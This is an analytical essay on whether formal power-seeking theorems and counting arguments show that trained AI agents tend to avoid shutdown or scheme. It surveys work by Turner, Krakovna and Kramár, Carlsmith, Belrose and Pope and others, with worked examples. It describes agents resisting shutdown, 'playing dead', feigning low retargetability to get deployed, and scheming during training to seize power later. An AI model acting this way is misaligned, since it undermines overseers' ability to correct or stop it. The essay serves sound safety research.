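Turner worked out a version of this idea in which rewards depend on a few features of each state. In one example, an agent on a small grid can go left, where it can reach a triangle, or right, where it can reach a circle or a star. If each square counts as a separate outcome, the guarantee is only that at least half of the rearranged goals favour going right. If goals can depend only on which shape the agent is standing on, the guarantee rises to two thirds.

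A different choice of features can weaken the result. If an agent's goals can depend only on whether it is alive or dead, swapping the values a goal assigns to the two turns every goal that favours survival into one that favours death. Equal numbers of goals then favour survival and death, although counting individual states might have favoured survival by a thousand to one or more. An argument that most goals favour survival therefore needs evidence that the agent's goal distinguishes between many ways of being alive.

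In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramár assume that a trained agent's goal is a set of internal representations of outcomes it favours or disfavours. Turner also later came to think that the theorems are informative about the goals an agent uses in its internal planning. If so, the relevant list of outcomes is inside the trained system, and we would have to study the system to find it.

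To do the count, we would need to know which distinctions the system represents, which of them affect its goal, and which of the resulting outcomes it can bring about. We would also need to know how likely training is to produce each of the rearranged goals, since the weighted bound depends on those probabilities. Someone who knew all this would already know a lot about the trained objective and might be able to check directly whether it favours shutdown. The count is more useful to someone who knows which outcomes an agent cares about but has no reason to expect it to value some of them more than others.

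## Does the tendency hold for agents that are trained and not optimal?

The tendency does not depend on exact optimality. In the sequel to the 2021 paper, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved that most arrangements of an agent's rewards will lead it to the larger set of options even if it chooses carelessly or perversely, as long as its choices depend only on how much each option is worth. For trained agents, they proved the result for one very simple learner and argued informally that it holds for more capable ones, but they did not train agents to check.

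### What retargetability means

Turner and Tadepalli treat an agent as a procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and gives a probability for each outcome. A parameter favours one set of outcomes over another if it makes the agent more likely to end up in the first set than in the second. The procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. In the Pac-Man example, A is death and B contains the cherry and the apple. If the agent picks whatever it values most, swapping the values of death and the cherry is such a permutation. Because the procedure is simply retargetable, at least as many members of each orbit favour B as favour A.

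A stronger property, n-fold retargetability, gives a larger majority. It requires n permutations for each orbit, which must meet three conditions when they act on the parameters that favour A:

1. Every permutation produces a parameter that favours B.
2. Every parameter produced in this way belongs to the set under consideration.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even if they start from different ones.

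Theorem 3.6 states that in every orbit, at least n times as many parameters then favour B as favour A. To prove it, suppose that k members of an orbit favour A. The first permutation turns them into k different members that favour B, because a permutation never maps two parameters to the same one. Each of the other permutations also produces k members that favour B, and the third condition ensures that no two permutations produce the same member. The n permutations therefore produce nk members that favour B. The two-to-one majority for survival in Pac-Man follows from this theorem.

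The proof does not assume that the agent maximizes anything or sees the full state of its environment. This makes the theorem easier to apply to trained systems, and *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* later uses it for goals that fit an agent's training data.

### Which ways of choosing qualify

The table applies six ways of choosing to the Pac-Man example, with the values 10, 5 and 0 assigned to the three outcomes in every possible order.

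| How the agent chooses | Assignments favouring fruit | Assignments favouring death | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest value | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks the lowest value | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Satisficer with a threshold of 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Picks an outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks death | 0 | 6 | 0 |

A Boltzmann-rational agent usually picks the best outcome but sometimes a worse one. Its probability of choosing an outcome is proportional to e^(value/T), and a higher T makes its choices more random. At T = 1, its probability of choosing the outcome worth 10 is above 99 percent.

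A satisficer picks at random among all the outcomes that are good enough. If death is worth 10 or 5, death and one fruit are both good enough, and the agent is equally likely to choose either. If death is worth 0, the agent always picks a fruit. Turner and Tadepalli write that this agent, too, is more likely to pick a fruit than death in two thirds of the assignments, but by their own figures this is true in only one third, and the two are equally likely in the rest. The theorem still holds, because no assignment makes death more likely than fruit. Averaged over all six assignments, the satisficer picks a fruit two thirds of the time.

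The first four agents all qualify because they respond only to how much each option is worth. If we move death's value to the cherry, each agent treats the cherry as it used to treat death. Turner and Tadepalli prove that any procedure that depends only on the expected values of the options has the tendency, provided that B contains n copies of A and the swaps leave the whole set of options unchanged. So making an agent less ambitious, such as by having it settle for "good enough", doesn't remove the tendency.

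The larger set must contain copies of the smaller one, and having more options is not enough. Suppose there are three outcomes, worth 10, 9 and 0 in some order. A offers one of them for certain, while B offers two gambles between the other two, one at 70:30 and the other at 30:70. The certain outcome is best in four of the six orders, even though B has twice as many options. This matters for trained agents because they often can't be sure of getting the outcome they aim for.

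The agent that picks an outcome at random qualifies only because the definition restricts what happens to parameters that favour A, and this agent has no such parameters. An agent that always picked the cherry would qualify for the same reason, even though no reward could change its behaviour. The agent that always picks death fails because it favours A under every parameter, and no permutation changes that.

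Picking a random outcome is different from acting at random. A Pac-Man player who pressed random buttons would soon run into a ghost, but one who picked a random ending and steered towards it would usually have to survive first. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. An untrained agent is more like the driver turning the wheel at random, so the tendency can appear only once training has taught the agent how to reach distant outcomes.

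### The argument from Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's main example of training is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects treasure. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether most reward functions would lead an agent to leave the first room.

The first result covers only the player's first move, which can be up, down, left, right or a jump. If each move has its own reward, an agent that picks the best move will choose something other than "down" under at least four times as many rearrangements of those rewards as lead it to choose "down". The same ratio provably holds for a simple learner that tries moves for 100 rounds, mostly repeating the best one so far but sometimes exploring. If it explores 10 percent of the time, it has at least a 92 percent chance of learning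 the best move, according to the paper's formula.

This majority does not always favour survival. If every move except "down" killed the player, most rewards for moves would lead to death, while most rewards for later outcomes would lead the player to go down and live. The theorem therefore gives reason to worry about trained agents only if training can steer them between outcomes, not just between moves.

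The paper next considers rewards that depend only on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. A player who leaves the first room can reach far more screens, with different rooms, scores and inventories. If an agent maximizes this reward, the rewards that favour leaving outnumber those that favour staying by a factor of at least the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. But this count lets every screen have its own reward, and the paper concedes that such rewards would look like "random noise" to a person.

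A third kind of reward is closer to what a designer might write. It adds a fixed number of points for each key, sword, torch and amulet in the final inventory, so four weights describe the reward function. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with one key or with nothing. An agent that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Because the key's weight can be swapped with each of the other three, at least three times as many rearrangements of positive weights lead a reward-maximizing agent to leave as to stay.

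To extend this to learning, Turner and Tadepalli imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, where there is a sword. Suppose every item has a different positive weight and training produces an agent that stays in the first room with the key. They argue the key must then be worth more than the sword, since the agent would otherwise have gone to get it. Swapping the two weights makes the agent leave the first room.

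The swap explains less here than it seems to. By the paper's own account, an agent that explores those rooms can also finish with both a sword and a key, which is worth more than a key alone under any positive weights. A learner good enough to find this combination would leave the room both before and after the swap, because every item adds to its score and most items are elsewhere. We can see this without counting rearrangements.

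Swapping the weights has no effect when every item is worth zero, and a learner that gets no reward will tend to stay where it is. Turner and Tadepalli exclude this case.

### Why better learners are easier to retarget

An algorithm that never discovers the other rooms in Montezuma's Revenge can't learn to visit them, whatever the reward. Turner and Tadepalli's example is DQN, a 2015 algorithm that learned to play many other Atari games. In published results, the basic version scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, so they infer that it never obtained the first key. If only items earn points, DQN would receive zero reward at every step under any weights, so training would produce the same behaviour and swapping the weights could not make it leave the room.

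They expect the opposite for Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that solved the game by returning to places it had already reached and exploring from there. Because Go-Explore can find many inventories and remember how to reach them, changing the weights should change which inventory it pursues. The reasoning is sensible, but they based this prediction on earlier results and the game's map and did not retrain either algorithm with swapped weights.

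Turner and Tadepalli speculate from this contrast that better learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because a good algorithm can learn many different tasks. On their account, the reason agents in 2022 didn't resist shutdown was that they couldn't learn such complicated behaviour, not that their rewards gave them no reason to. If they are right, the tendency will grow as training improves, though that would not settle which rewards people will train with.

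### A criterion for training, and how to test it

Turner had proposed a more general criterion in 2021. It treats training as a procedure that takes in a utility function u and produces a policy, with some randomness from factors such as the network's starting weights. Write f(A | u) for the probability that the trained policy brings about an outcome in A. Suppose that B contains n copies of A, and that φ is any of the n swaps that exchange A with one of its copies. The criterion requires that

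f(A | u) ≤ f(φ·A | φ·u)

for each of these swaps and every utility function in a set that includes all its own permutations. In words, if we move the rewards from A to a copy of A, training must reach the copy at least as often as it used to reach A. If so, at least n times as many members of each orbit favour B as favour A.

To see why, suppose that training on u reaches A more often than B. After the swap, training reaches the copy, and therefore B, at least as often as it reached A before. Swapping again restores u, so the criterion also works in reverse. This means that after the first swap, training reaches A no more often than it reached the copy before, and therefore no more often than it reached B before. So after the swap, training reaches B more often than A.

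Turner worked through a small example in which three actions lead to candy, chocolate and a hug, and only one of the three results is rewarded. He used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action by trying it. With 100 steps of training and 10 percent exploration, the agent learns the rewarded action about 99.6 percent of the time, whichever action it is. The criterion holds, and for any two of the results, the agent is more likely to learn to choose one of them than the third in two of the three possible placements of the reward.

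He also showed how easily the criterion can fail. Suppose there are a trillion actions, of which two lead to chocolate and the rest are split between candy and hugs. In 100 steps, the agent has at most about a one in five billion chance of finding the chocolate, so if the reward is moved from candy to chocolate, the agent almost certainly won't learn to choose chocolate. With unlimited training it would eventually find the chocolate, but real training is limited, and some outcomes are much harder to find than others.

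Turner suggested testing the criterion by training agents in simulated environments on a variety of rewards and checking whether their behaviour changes to match. For example, a simulated robot that learns to run in one direction when rewarded for it should learn to run equally well in another when the reward changes. In Minecraft, researchers could reward agents for reaching different parts of the map. Most destinations are far away, so capable agents would often begin by getting a horse or finding a shortcut, while weak agents would wander near the start whatever the reward.

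Turner would conclude that retargetable training was not a source of power-seeking if training could not easily be redirected between reasonable objectives. But he cautioned that trained systems might pretend to be hard to retarget so that people would deploy them.

### Turner's list of escapes

Turner listed several ways a system could avoid the theorems' conclusion. The most important is for its designers to know a lot about the objective they will specify. In his example, the agent sees a green pixel whenever it has sought power, and its utility function gives zero if that pixel ever appears. Most rearrangements of this function would still favour power-seeking, but we would know the agent has the original. Turner thought relying on such knowledge was risky, because much of the difficulty of alignment is not knowing what an objective will lead to.

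Another way to avoid this tendency is to use a procedure biased towards the smaller set of options. Turner's main example is imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy demonstrations. A utility function can't redirect such a system, which will tend to repeat the ordinary behaviour it was shown. However, an imitator may struggle to do anything its demonstrators can't.

However, we can redirect an imitator by changing its demonstrations. If we replaced every example of someone accepting shutdown with an example of someone resisting it, a good imitator would learn to resist. So if we treat the demonstrations as the parameter, imitation can be retargetable too, and the theorem could apply to it. Imitation still seems safer because developers know roughly what their demonstrations contain and wouldn't choose the altered ones. This is a case of the first escape, since the protection comes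 from knowledge of the parameter rather than a failure of retargetability.

The rest of the list is less promising. The symmetries between options may fail, and Turner thought they often would, but he expected a similar tendency to survive small irregularities. The theorems may not cover some kinds of environment for technical reasons, but that would not show that agents in those environments are safe. People could also avoid building agents and instead study what a trained model has learned, an approach known as microscope AI.

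### Would most rewards that people use lead to power-seeking?

In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI system an incentive to take over the world. This prediction goes beyond the theorems, which concern keeping options open, not takeover. It also concerns possible objectives, of which people use only a few.

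If a training method is retargetable, changing the reward would change the behaviour. This is expected of a capable training method, since people use rewards to shape behaviour. But retargetability does not imply that people are likely to use the changed reward. Theorem 3.6 lets us leave implausible rewards out of the count, but its second condition then requires the rearranged rewards to be plausible too. The theorem still gives equal weight to each reward that remains.

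Applying the theorem to training makes equal weights harder to defend. The parameter in the 2021 theorems is the agent's goal, which nobody can observe directly, whereas in the training version it is the reward function, and developers know which one they used. They may not know what behaviour it will produce, which is Turner's reason for distrusting the first escape, but counting other reward functions doesn't measure that uncertainty.

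A defender of the theorems could reply that mistakes in training might have the same effect as rearranging the reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would give agents different internal goals, so a badly chosen reward could give an agent one that favours power. This is plausible, but how often it happens depends on which mistakes are likely, as it did for λ. Thorstad expects many of his objections to the 2021 theorems to apply to the later ones too, and he is right on this point.

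A better argument, which doesn't rely on counting, is that many useful rewards depend on finishing a task, and an agent that is shut down halfway won't finish it. Such a reward favours staying on unless something else in the reward or the training counts against it. This argument is about rewards people actually use, and it suggests that developers can counter the tendency by rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown. If training is as retargetable as Turner and Tadepalli expect, that should change the agent's behaviour, at least in situations like those in training.

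Researchers could measure how common power-seeking is among realistic rewards by training many agents on the kinds of reward that developers use and recording how many avoid shutdown or gather resources they don't need. Turner's proposed test would not measure this, because it checks whether behaviour follows a rearranged reward, even if nobody is likely to use that reward. As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have run either test on trained agents across a wide range of reward functions.

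## Does it hold for goals that fit the training data?

The power-seeking result holds for goals that fit the training data, but only if training leaves an agent's values in new situations completely open. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár proved this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, the most direct response to the objection that training does not pick goals at random. They count only the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. At least n/(n + 1) of these favour avoiding shutdown in a new situation, where n is the number of states there that the agent could keep returning to. But the count gives every remaining goal the same weight, so it is still open to the objection that training may favour some of them over others.

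### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Krakovna and Kramár divide the states of an environment into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. They define the training-compatible goal set as every reward function under which the trained agent's action in each visited state is the best one available. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the far end of the training levels, so the set includes both getting the coin and reaching the end. An agent that learns the wrong goal may show goal misgeneralization, competently pursuing an unintended goal in new situations even though the training feedback was correct.

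The theorem assumes that training gives the agent one goal from this set, picked uniformly at random. The network only has to act as if it were maximizing a reward function, both in training and in the new situation; it doesn't have to store one. This still limits which agents the theorem covers, because an agent that had learned a set of habits could look optimal in training and then behave in a new situation in a way that serves no consistent goal. Later versions of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cite the theorem as extending the power-seeking results to agents that learn internally represented goals, but the theorem assumes that agents learn such goals and doesn't show that they do.

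### How the proof works

The agent starts in a state it never visited in training. One action always leads to a shutdown state, where the run ends. The other actions lead to further states, which are also new. Some of these are recurrent, meaning the agent can follow a policy that is certain to keep bringing it back to them. All rewards are zero or more.

The agent never visited the new states in training, so their rewards didn't affect its training performance. If we rearrange those rewards, a goal that fit the training data should still fit it.

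Suppose we take a goal that favours shutdown and swap the shutdown state's reward with that of a recurrent state. The agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, but it collects the recurrent state's reward on every visit. If the discount rate γ is 0.9 and the agent can enter the recurrent state in one step and stay there, its discounted number of visits is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

| | Shutdown reward | Recurrent state's reward | Value of shutting down | Value of carrying on |
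|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 5 | 0.4 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.6 |
| After the swap | 0.4 | 5 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.9 × 5 × 10 = 45 |

The same thing happens for any numbers. Let x be the shutdown reward, y the recurrent state's reward and V the discounted number of visits. If shutting down is optimal, x must be at least Vy, so x is larger than y as long as V is greater than 1 and the rewards are not both zero. After the swap, carrying on is worth at least γVx and shutting down is worth only γy, so the agent carries on.

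With n recurrent states, there are n such swaps. Each moves the high shutdown reward to a different state, so each produces a different goal. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about retargetable procedures then implies that for every compatible goal that favours shutdown, at least n favour avoiding it. With 99 recurrent states, at least 99 percent of the compatible goals that favour one or the other favour avoiding shutdown.

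The proof doesn't cover the case where every state the agent could reach is worth zero. The swap then changes nothing, and an indifferent agent might always shut down. This almost never happens if rewards are drawn at random from a continuous range. But it could easily happen to an agent whose training rewarded only a few specific outcomes, since it might place no value on anything unfamiliar.

### Which states count towards n

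Krakovna and Kramár assume a high discount rate, though it doesn't have to be very high if the recurrent states are nearby. A state counts towards n if the agent's discounted number of visits to it is greater than 1. A state where the agent can stay therefore counts if the agent can reach it within 22 steps at γ = 0.9, or within 459 steps at γ = 0.99. So n grows as the agent becomes more far-sighted.

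The proof also assumes that the agent can get to any reachable state with certainty. If the agent had only a one in ten chance of entering the recurrent state in the example, the expected number of visits would fall from 10 to 1, and the state would no longer count. Raising γ to 0.99 would bring the number back to 10.

The assumption of finitely many states is less of a worry in itself, because we can approximate a continuous environment by dividing it finely. But n then depends on how finely we divide it, and serial numbers on shutdown states caused the same problem for the original theorems.

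### Could the agent have gone there in training?

The paper also assumes a large change between training and the new situation, meaning that the agent can't get from the new state back to any state it visited in training. The proof does not seem to need this assumption, since a way back to rewarding states would only give the agent another reason to carry on.

The proof requires that the agent could not get from the training states to the new ones, a condition the paper leaves unstated. A goal belongs to the compatible set only if the agent's action in training was better than every alternative, including any that led to a new state.

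Suppose the agent spent its training in a room where it got a reward of 1 at every step, which is worth 9 at γ = 0.9. It never used the room's door, which leads to the state where it can shut down or carry on. Under the goal in the table, using the door and then shutting down would have been worth 0.81 × 5, or about 4, so staying in the room was right. After the swap, using the door and carrying on would have been worth 0.81 × 5 × 10, or about 40. An agent with the swapped goal would have left the room, so only the goal that favours shutdown fits the training data.

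The missing condition is met when developers move a trained agent to a separate environment, such as a new set of game levels. It fails when the agent could have reached the new situation by itself. In that case, its behaviour in training gives some information about the unseen states, because none of them can have been valuable enough to make leaving worthwhile.

### What happens when rewards can be negative

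The proof fails without the assumption that rewards are never negative. Suppose that the shutdown state has a reward of −1 and the recurrent state has a reward of −0.5. With γ = 0.9, shutting down is worth −0.9 and carrying on is worth −4.5, so the agent shuts down. After the swap, shutting down is worth −0.45 and carrying on is worth −9, so it shuts down again. A far-sighted agent shuts down in both cases because it would receive the recurrent state's penalty forever but receives the shutdown penalty only once.

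The table shows new calculations for random goals. From the new state, the agent can shut down or enter any of n states and stay there. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from the range shown, and γ is 0.9. The percentages are the share of goals under which the agent avoids shutdown.

| States where it can stay (n) | Minimum in the theorem | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 |
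|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 75% | 99.98% | 87% | 14% |
| 10 | 91% | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 38% |

When rewards can be positive or negative, the agent has reason to avoid shutdown if at least one available state has a positive reward, and with several states to choose from, one usually does. If every state has a negative reward, the agent tends to prefer shutdown instead. A higher γ makes shutdown less attractive when rewards are positive and more attractive when they are all negative.

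Goals of this kind are plausible. Designers often subtract a small amount from the reward at every step so that an agent will finish its task quickly, and an agent could learn to value finishing for its own sake. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, describe an extreme case that Martin and colleagues analysed in 2016. An optimal agent whose rewards are negative everywhere except in a "death" state, where the reward is zero, will head for that state as soon as it can. Gunter and colleagues note that such an agent is fairly safe but not very useful.

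The sign of the rewards matters only because the agent collects the shutdown reward once. In the 2021 theorems, the agent stays in the shutdown state and collects its reward at every step. Under that rule, the share of random goals that favour avoiding shutdown is exactly n/(n + 1) for all three ranges in the table, and adding the same number to every reward changes no choices. But if the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, adding 1 to both rewards in the negative example makes shutting down worth 0 and carrying on worth 4.5, so the agent now carries on.

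Rewarding shutdown only once also prevents the result from being reversed by adding more shutdown states. In the original environment, 76 percent of random goals favoured shutdown when there were ten shutdown states to choose from. In this version, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent has one other state where it can stay, shutdown can be the better choice only if that state's reward is below 0.1. This happens for at most 10 percent of random goals, however many shutdown states there are. So part of the tendency to avoid shutdown comes from the choice to reward it only once, and neither way of modelling shutdown is obviously right for a trained agent. Under a goal such as "leave the factory tidy", the state of the factory might still matter long after the agent had been switched off.

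### What the random draw assumes about learning

The most important assumption is that every compatible goal is equally likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls it Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward. He notes that it needs adjusting if there are infinitely many possible reward functions, for instance by bounding and rounding rewards. This is easy to fix, because the proof works as long as each goal is as likely as its swapped versions. In the bound introduced earlier, this means λ has to be 1 for swaps among unseen states.

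Thorstad objects that this makes training irrelevant to any situation the agent has not already met. He asks the reader to imagine finding someone's pet albino snake unattended. You could steal it, kill it, use it to frighten children or walk away. You have probably never been in this situation, but you know from experience not to steal, and having more options doesn't make you much less likely to walk away. If your values for unfamiliar situations were drawn at random, your chance of walking away would be at most one half, and it would fall with each added option.

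The objection is right about what the theorem assumes. Suppose that developers train an agent in a thousand rooms, rewarding it for switching itself off when asked, and then put it in a room with a different carpet. If the agent can see the carpet, every state in this room is new, and the theorem gives the same n/(n + 1) as it would if the developers had punished the agent for switching off, or had only taught it to play chess. Thorstad expects the range of likely mistakes to narrow as systems train in more environments, but in the theorem, extra training narrows the possibilities only in the states the agent visits.

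If an agent's values depended on features of a situation, such as whether someone had asked it to switch off, they could carry over to the new room. Any feature the new room shared with the old ones would have the same value in both. Swapping the new room's rewards would mean changing that value, and the changed goal might no longer fit the thousand old rooms. The permutation argument would still apply to features that never came up in training, but there may be far fewer of these than new states.

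The model's assumptions about what the agent knows and what it values are also in tension. To choose optimally in the new situation, the agent must know which action will shut it down and how to reach the recurrent states. It has never been in that situation, so this knowledge must come from training or be built in. If it comes from training, the theorem assumes that training can teach an agent how new states work but nothing about what they are worth. Goal misgeneralization shows that skills can carry over better than the intended goal, but not that skills carry over perfectly and values not at all.

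Applied consistently, the assumption would also predict much more than resistance to shutdown. A robot's camera rarely records exactly the same image twice, so nearly everything the robot sees after training is new in the paper's sense. If the robot assigned random values to these states, it would have no particular reason to keep doing its job.

### Why the assumption is more plausible here than for all goals

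The random draw is still easier to defend here than a uniform draw from a whole orbit, because Krakovna and Kramár exclude every goal that conflicts with the training data and assume ignorance only about the rest. Critics can't simply reply that designers choose rewards carefully, because carefully chosen rewards may not cover a situation that never arose in training. They have to appeal to inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

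In some situations, which might include an agent's first real opportunity to copy itself to another computer, nobody can say with much confidence which way that bias points. Thorstad accepts a version of this worry, granting that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks, and that adding more would be sensible. But he points out that the theorem doesn't show that these situations are far enough from ordinary training to be dangerous.

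Even if we really are ignorant, whether we get n/(n + 1) depends on which possibilities we treat as equally likely, as in the Pac-Man example of death and fruit.

In reply to criticism from Turner, Krakovna has since agreed that the assumption that an agent learns a goal from the compatible set is strong and might not hold. She also accepted that the set is a poor guide to a network's general behaviour in new situations. But she argued that the set can still be used to predict power-seeking, because many different goals lead to it. She thought the argument would also hold if an agent learned several compatible goals and pursued different ones in different situations.

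This defence is better than assuming a random draw, because it requires only that the likely goals mostly favour carrying on, even if some compatible goals are likelier than others. In CoinRun they do, since an agent shut down halfway reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. But the same reasoning gives the opposite answer for the agent trained in a thousand rooms, since the most natural goals that fit its training include switching off when asked. The prediction then comes from what the training rewarded, which the theorem leaves out.

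Krakovna also said that the result concerns standard reinforcement learning and was not meant for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This somewhat weakens Thorstad's appeal to the way today's leading systems generalize, because many of his examples are language models. It also means that the theorem is not intended as evidence about those systems. Thorstad notes that the paper also does not argue that settings like the one it studies are common, or that avoiding shutdown in them would lead to catastrophe.

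### When the new situation resembles the old one

In later work, Krakovna, Gunter and Liokumovich replace the assumption of complete ignorance with a measure of similarity. They ask whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will also do so in a slightly different one. They measure the difference between the environments with a bisimulation metric, under which two states are close if they give similar rewards and the same actions lead from them to similar states.

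The first result covers agents that are close to optimal for a known reward function. Suppose that, in one environment, every policy whose value is within ε of the optimum shuts down after at most N steps on average. Then, in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the optimum shuts down after at most N + 1 steps on average. In this setting, shutdown behaviour carries over to similar environments, which the 2023 theorem does not provide for.

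One important exception is a new environment with a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave. Gunter and colleagues call the use of such a state "playing dead". In their example, every action that used to lead to shutdown leads to the lookalike state instead. There the agent has a tiny chance at each step of getting back to a state where it can earn more reward, and an optimal agent takes that chance. The two environments can be arbitrarily close under the metric, yet the agent never shuts down. The example is less relevant to deception than the name suggests, since the altered environment offers no route to real shutdown, but it shows that a faulty off switch can be a very small change as measured by the metric.

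A second result covers systems with a fixed policy, including language models, even when their reward function is unknown. It treats the numbers that represent a model's input as the state and each piece of text the model produces as an action. If developers have measured how often the model shuts down in testing, the result limits how quickly the probability of shutdown can fall as inputs differ more from those tested.

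Gunter and colleagues warn that the changes their theorems allow may be too small to be useful. Their definition of safety is also weak, because an agent can resist shutdown for a while and still count as safe if it shuts down eventually. The result for near-optimal agents does not cover goal misgeneralization, since it requires us to already know which reward function the agent is pursuing. It could help with the agent in the room with a different carpet only if we first found out what that agent had learned to value in the thousand rooms.

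## Does training pick at random among the goals that fit?

Training almost certainly doesn't pick at random among the goals that fit. It strongly favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and in experiments where several goals fit, agents kept learning the same few recognizable ones. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* assumes instead that every goal that fits is equally likely. Belrose and Pope (2024) criticized this kind of assumption in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, pointing out that similar reasoning would predict that neural networks can't learn to add.

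### The overfitting analogy

A network overfits when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to generalize, because a network that generalizes must compute something fairly specific, while one that overfits can do almost anything with new examples. If training picked at random among the functions that fit the data, it would almost always produce a network that overfits.

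Belrose and Pope illustrate this with a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions from problems to answers is 19,999^100,000,000, or about 10^430,100,828. The network trained on 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions get all of those right, so counting only the functions that fit the training data lowers the exponent by only about a thousandth of one percent.

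Nearly all the remaining functions are useless on new problems. Belrose and Pope found that the share of them that solves more than half of the new problems was too small for standard software to compute. That share is below one in 10^184,000,000, according to a simple bound calculated for this report. The network still generalized to problems it had not seen.

Networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on their training data and badly on other data. These networks got nearly every training example right but did no better than chance on new ones. In one case, ordinary training reached 98.5 percent accuracy on new examples, even though many bad solutions lay close to the one it found. The counting argument also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, because they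 can represent more functions, but wider networks usually generalize better.

### The premise that the two arguments share

Belrose and Pope were criticizing an argument in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), not writing about the power-seeking theorems. The argument concerns scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later.

If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, a model that isn't scheming must value the coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness, because any of these could give it a reason to collect coins for now and wait for a better opportunity. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore get high reward, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

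If more goals of one kind fit the training, we need a further premise to conclude that training is likelier to produce that kind. Carlsmith says the most natural reading of the counting argument for scheming assumes that training "mimics a uniform distribution" over the individual models that get high reward. Krakovna and Kramár's theorem also relies on every candidate being equally likely, but its candidates are the reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour in training, which need not belong to schemers.

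The theorem's proof starts with a goal that fits the training data and swaps the rewards of two states the agent never visited. The new goal fits the data just as well. Similarly, in the addition example, we can take a function that adds correctly and swap its answers to two problems outside the training set, and it will still fit the training data.

If such swaps never changed a function's probability, trained networks would on average get at most about 0.01 percent of new problems right. The most common sum, 9,999, is the answer to only 10,000 of the 100 million problems, so a network that always gave that answer would do no better. Real networks do far better, so some of these swaps must change a function's probability. This removes any reason to assume by default that a goal and its swapped version are equally likely, which is what setting λ to 1 means. It doesn't directly refute the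 theorem, which is about rewards and needs only certain swaps.

### What Carlsmith believes

Carlsmith presents this "strict" counting argument but does not rely on it. He compares training to a man choosing a restaurant. Even if the town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, he may well choose a Mexican one if he prefers Mexican food. If we don't know which cuisine he prefers, we might spread our guesses more evenly over cuisines than over individual restaurants.

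He also shows how quickly selection can overcome a large numerical advantage. Suppose there are 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal, a ratio he made up. If each step of gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network bit by bit during training, can halve the set of candidates, then 100 extra steps cancel that advantage, which is not many in a very large training run. Whether the steps would have this effect depends on whether something in training favors non-schemers, such as the extra computation that scheming requires.

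Carlsmith is instead persuaded by an argument he calls "hazy". He reasons that many different goals could lead a model to scheme, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a strong reason to think training avoids schemers. He admits that this is informal and unprincipled. Belrose and Pope reply that people could have made the same hazy argument about overfitting and would have been wrong.

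That reply overlooks that a worry can be reasonable before the evidence comes in and still turn out to be mistaken. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general form of these arguments as applying only "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome. We now have a strong reason to expect networks to generalize, but that isn't automatically a strong reason to expect them not to scheme. Carlsmith's hazy argument is therefore still a reason not to dismiss scheming, but it can't support a precise figure such as n/(n + 1), which requires the strict version.

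### Counting programs instead of functions

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objected in the comments on the essay that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He agreed that nobody should count functions, but he said a sound argument would count the ways to implement each one, either as computer programs or as settings of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Hubinger's example is a set of data points that lie on a straight line. There seem to be a huge number of ways to memorize the points, since a program that memorizes them can do anything elsewhere. Many programs also compute the line, even though there seems to be only one way to learn it. We can take the shortest such program and add comments or other junk without changing what it computes.

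Another commenter imagined a network as a one-megabyte program, which has 8 million bits. Suppose a table of the training answers would fill half of it. The other 4 million bits can take any values, so 2^4,000,000 programs memorize. If a rule that fits the same data takes only 10,000 bits, the other 7,990,000 bits are free, so 2^7,990,000 programs use the rule. Programs that generalize then outnumber those that memorize by a factor of 2^3,990,000, so by this count we should expect generalization.

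This argument defends counting, but not the uniform draw over goals. Counting programs gives more probability to functions with short descriptions, and would do the same for goals. "Reach the coin" is short, but if we swap the rewards of two unseen states, we may also have to describe the exceptions, which takes more bits and makes the new goal less likely. So if Hubinger is right about what to count, a goal and its swapped version are not generally equally likely, and the theorem's assumption fails.

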